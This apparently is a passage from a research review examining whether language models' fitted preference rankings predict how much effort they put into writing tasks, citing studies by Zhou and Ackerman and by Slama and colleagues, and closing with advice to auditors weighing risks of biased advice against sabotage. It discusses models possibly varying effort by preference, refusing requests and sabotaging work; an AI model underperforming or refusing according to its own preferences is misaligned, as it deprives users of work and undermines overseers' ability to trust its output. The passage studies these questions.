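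Most of these outcomes were good ones, and somebody may prefer one charity to another but work equally hard for both. This would explain why high-ranked outcomes did no better than low-ranked ones, but not why they did no better than nothing at all. The result for harmful outcomes shows that the models didn't simply ignore what the sponsor would fund. But Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes as things that developers probably train models to avoid, without consulting the models' rankings. So the models may have been responding to that training and not to anything that the utilities measure.

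Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices are not evidence of goals that motivate a model elsewhere. However, they tested only the quality of writing and did not include the most advanced models. They also cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, while the results for task performance were mixed. These results and Mazeika and colleagues' question about the painting suggest that fitted utilities carry over better to other situations in which the model has to favour one option than to how much effort it makes. An auditor worried about biased advice therefore has more reason to take them seriously than one worried about sabotage.
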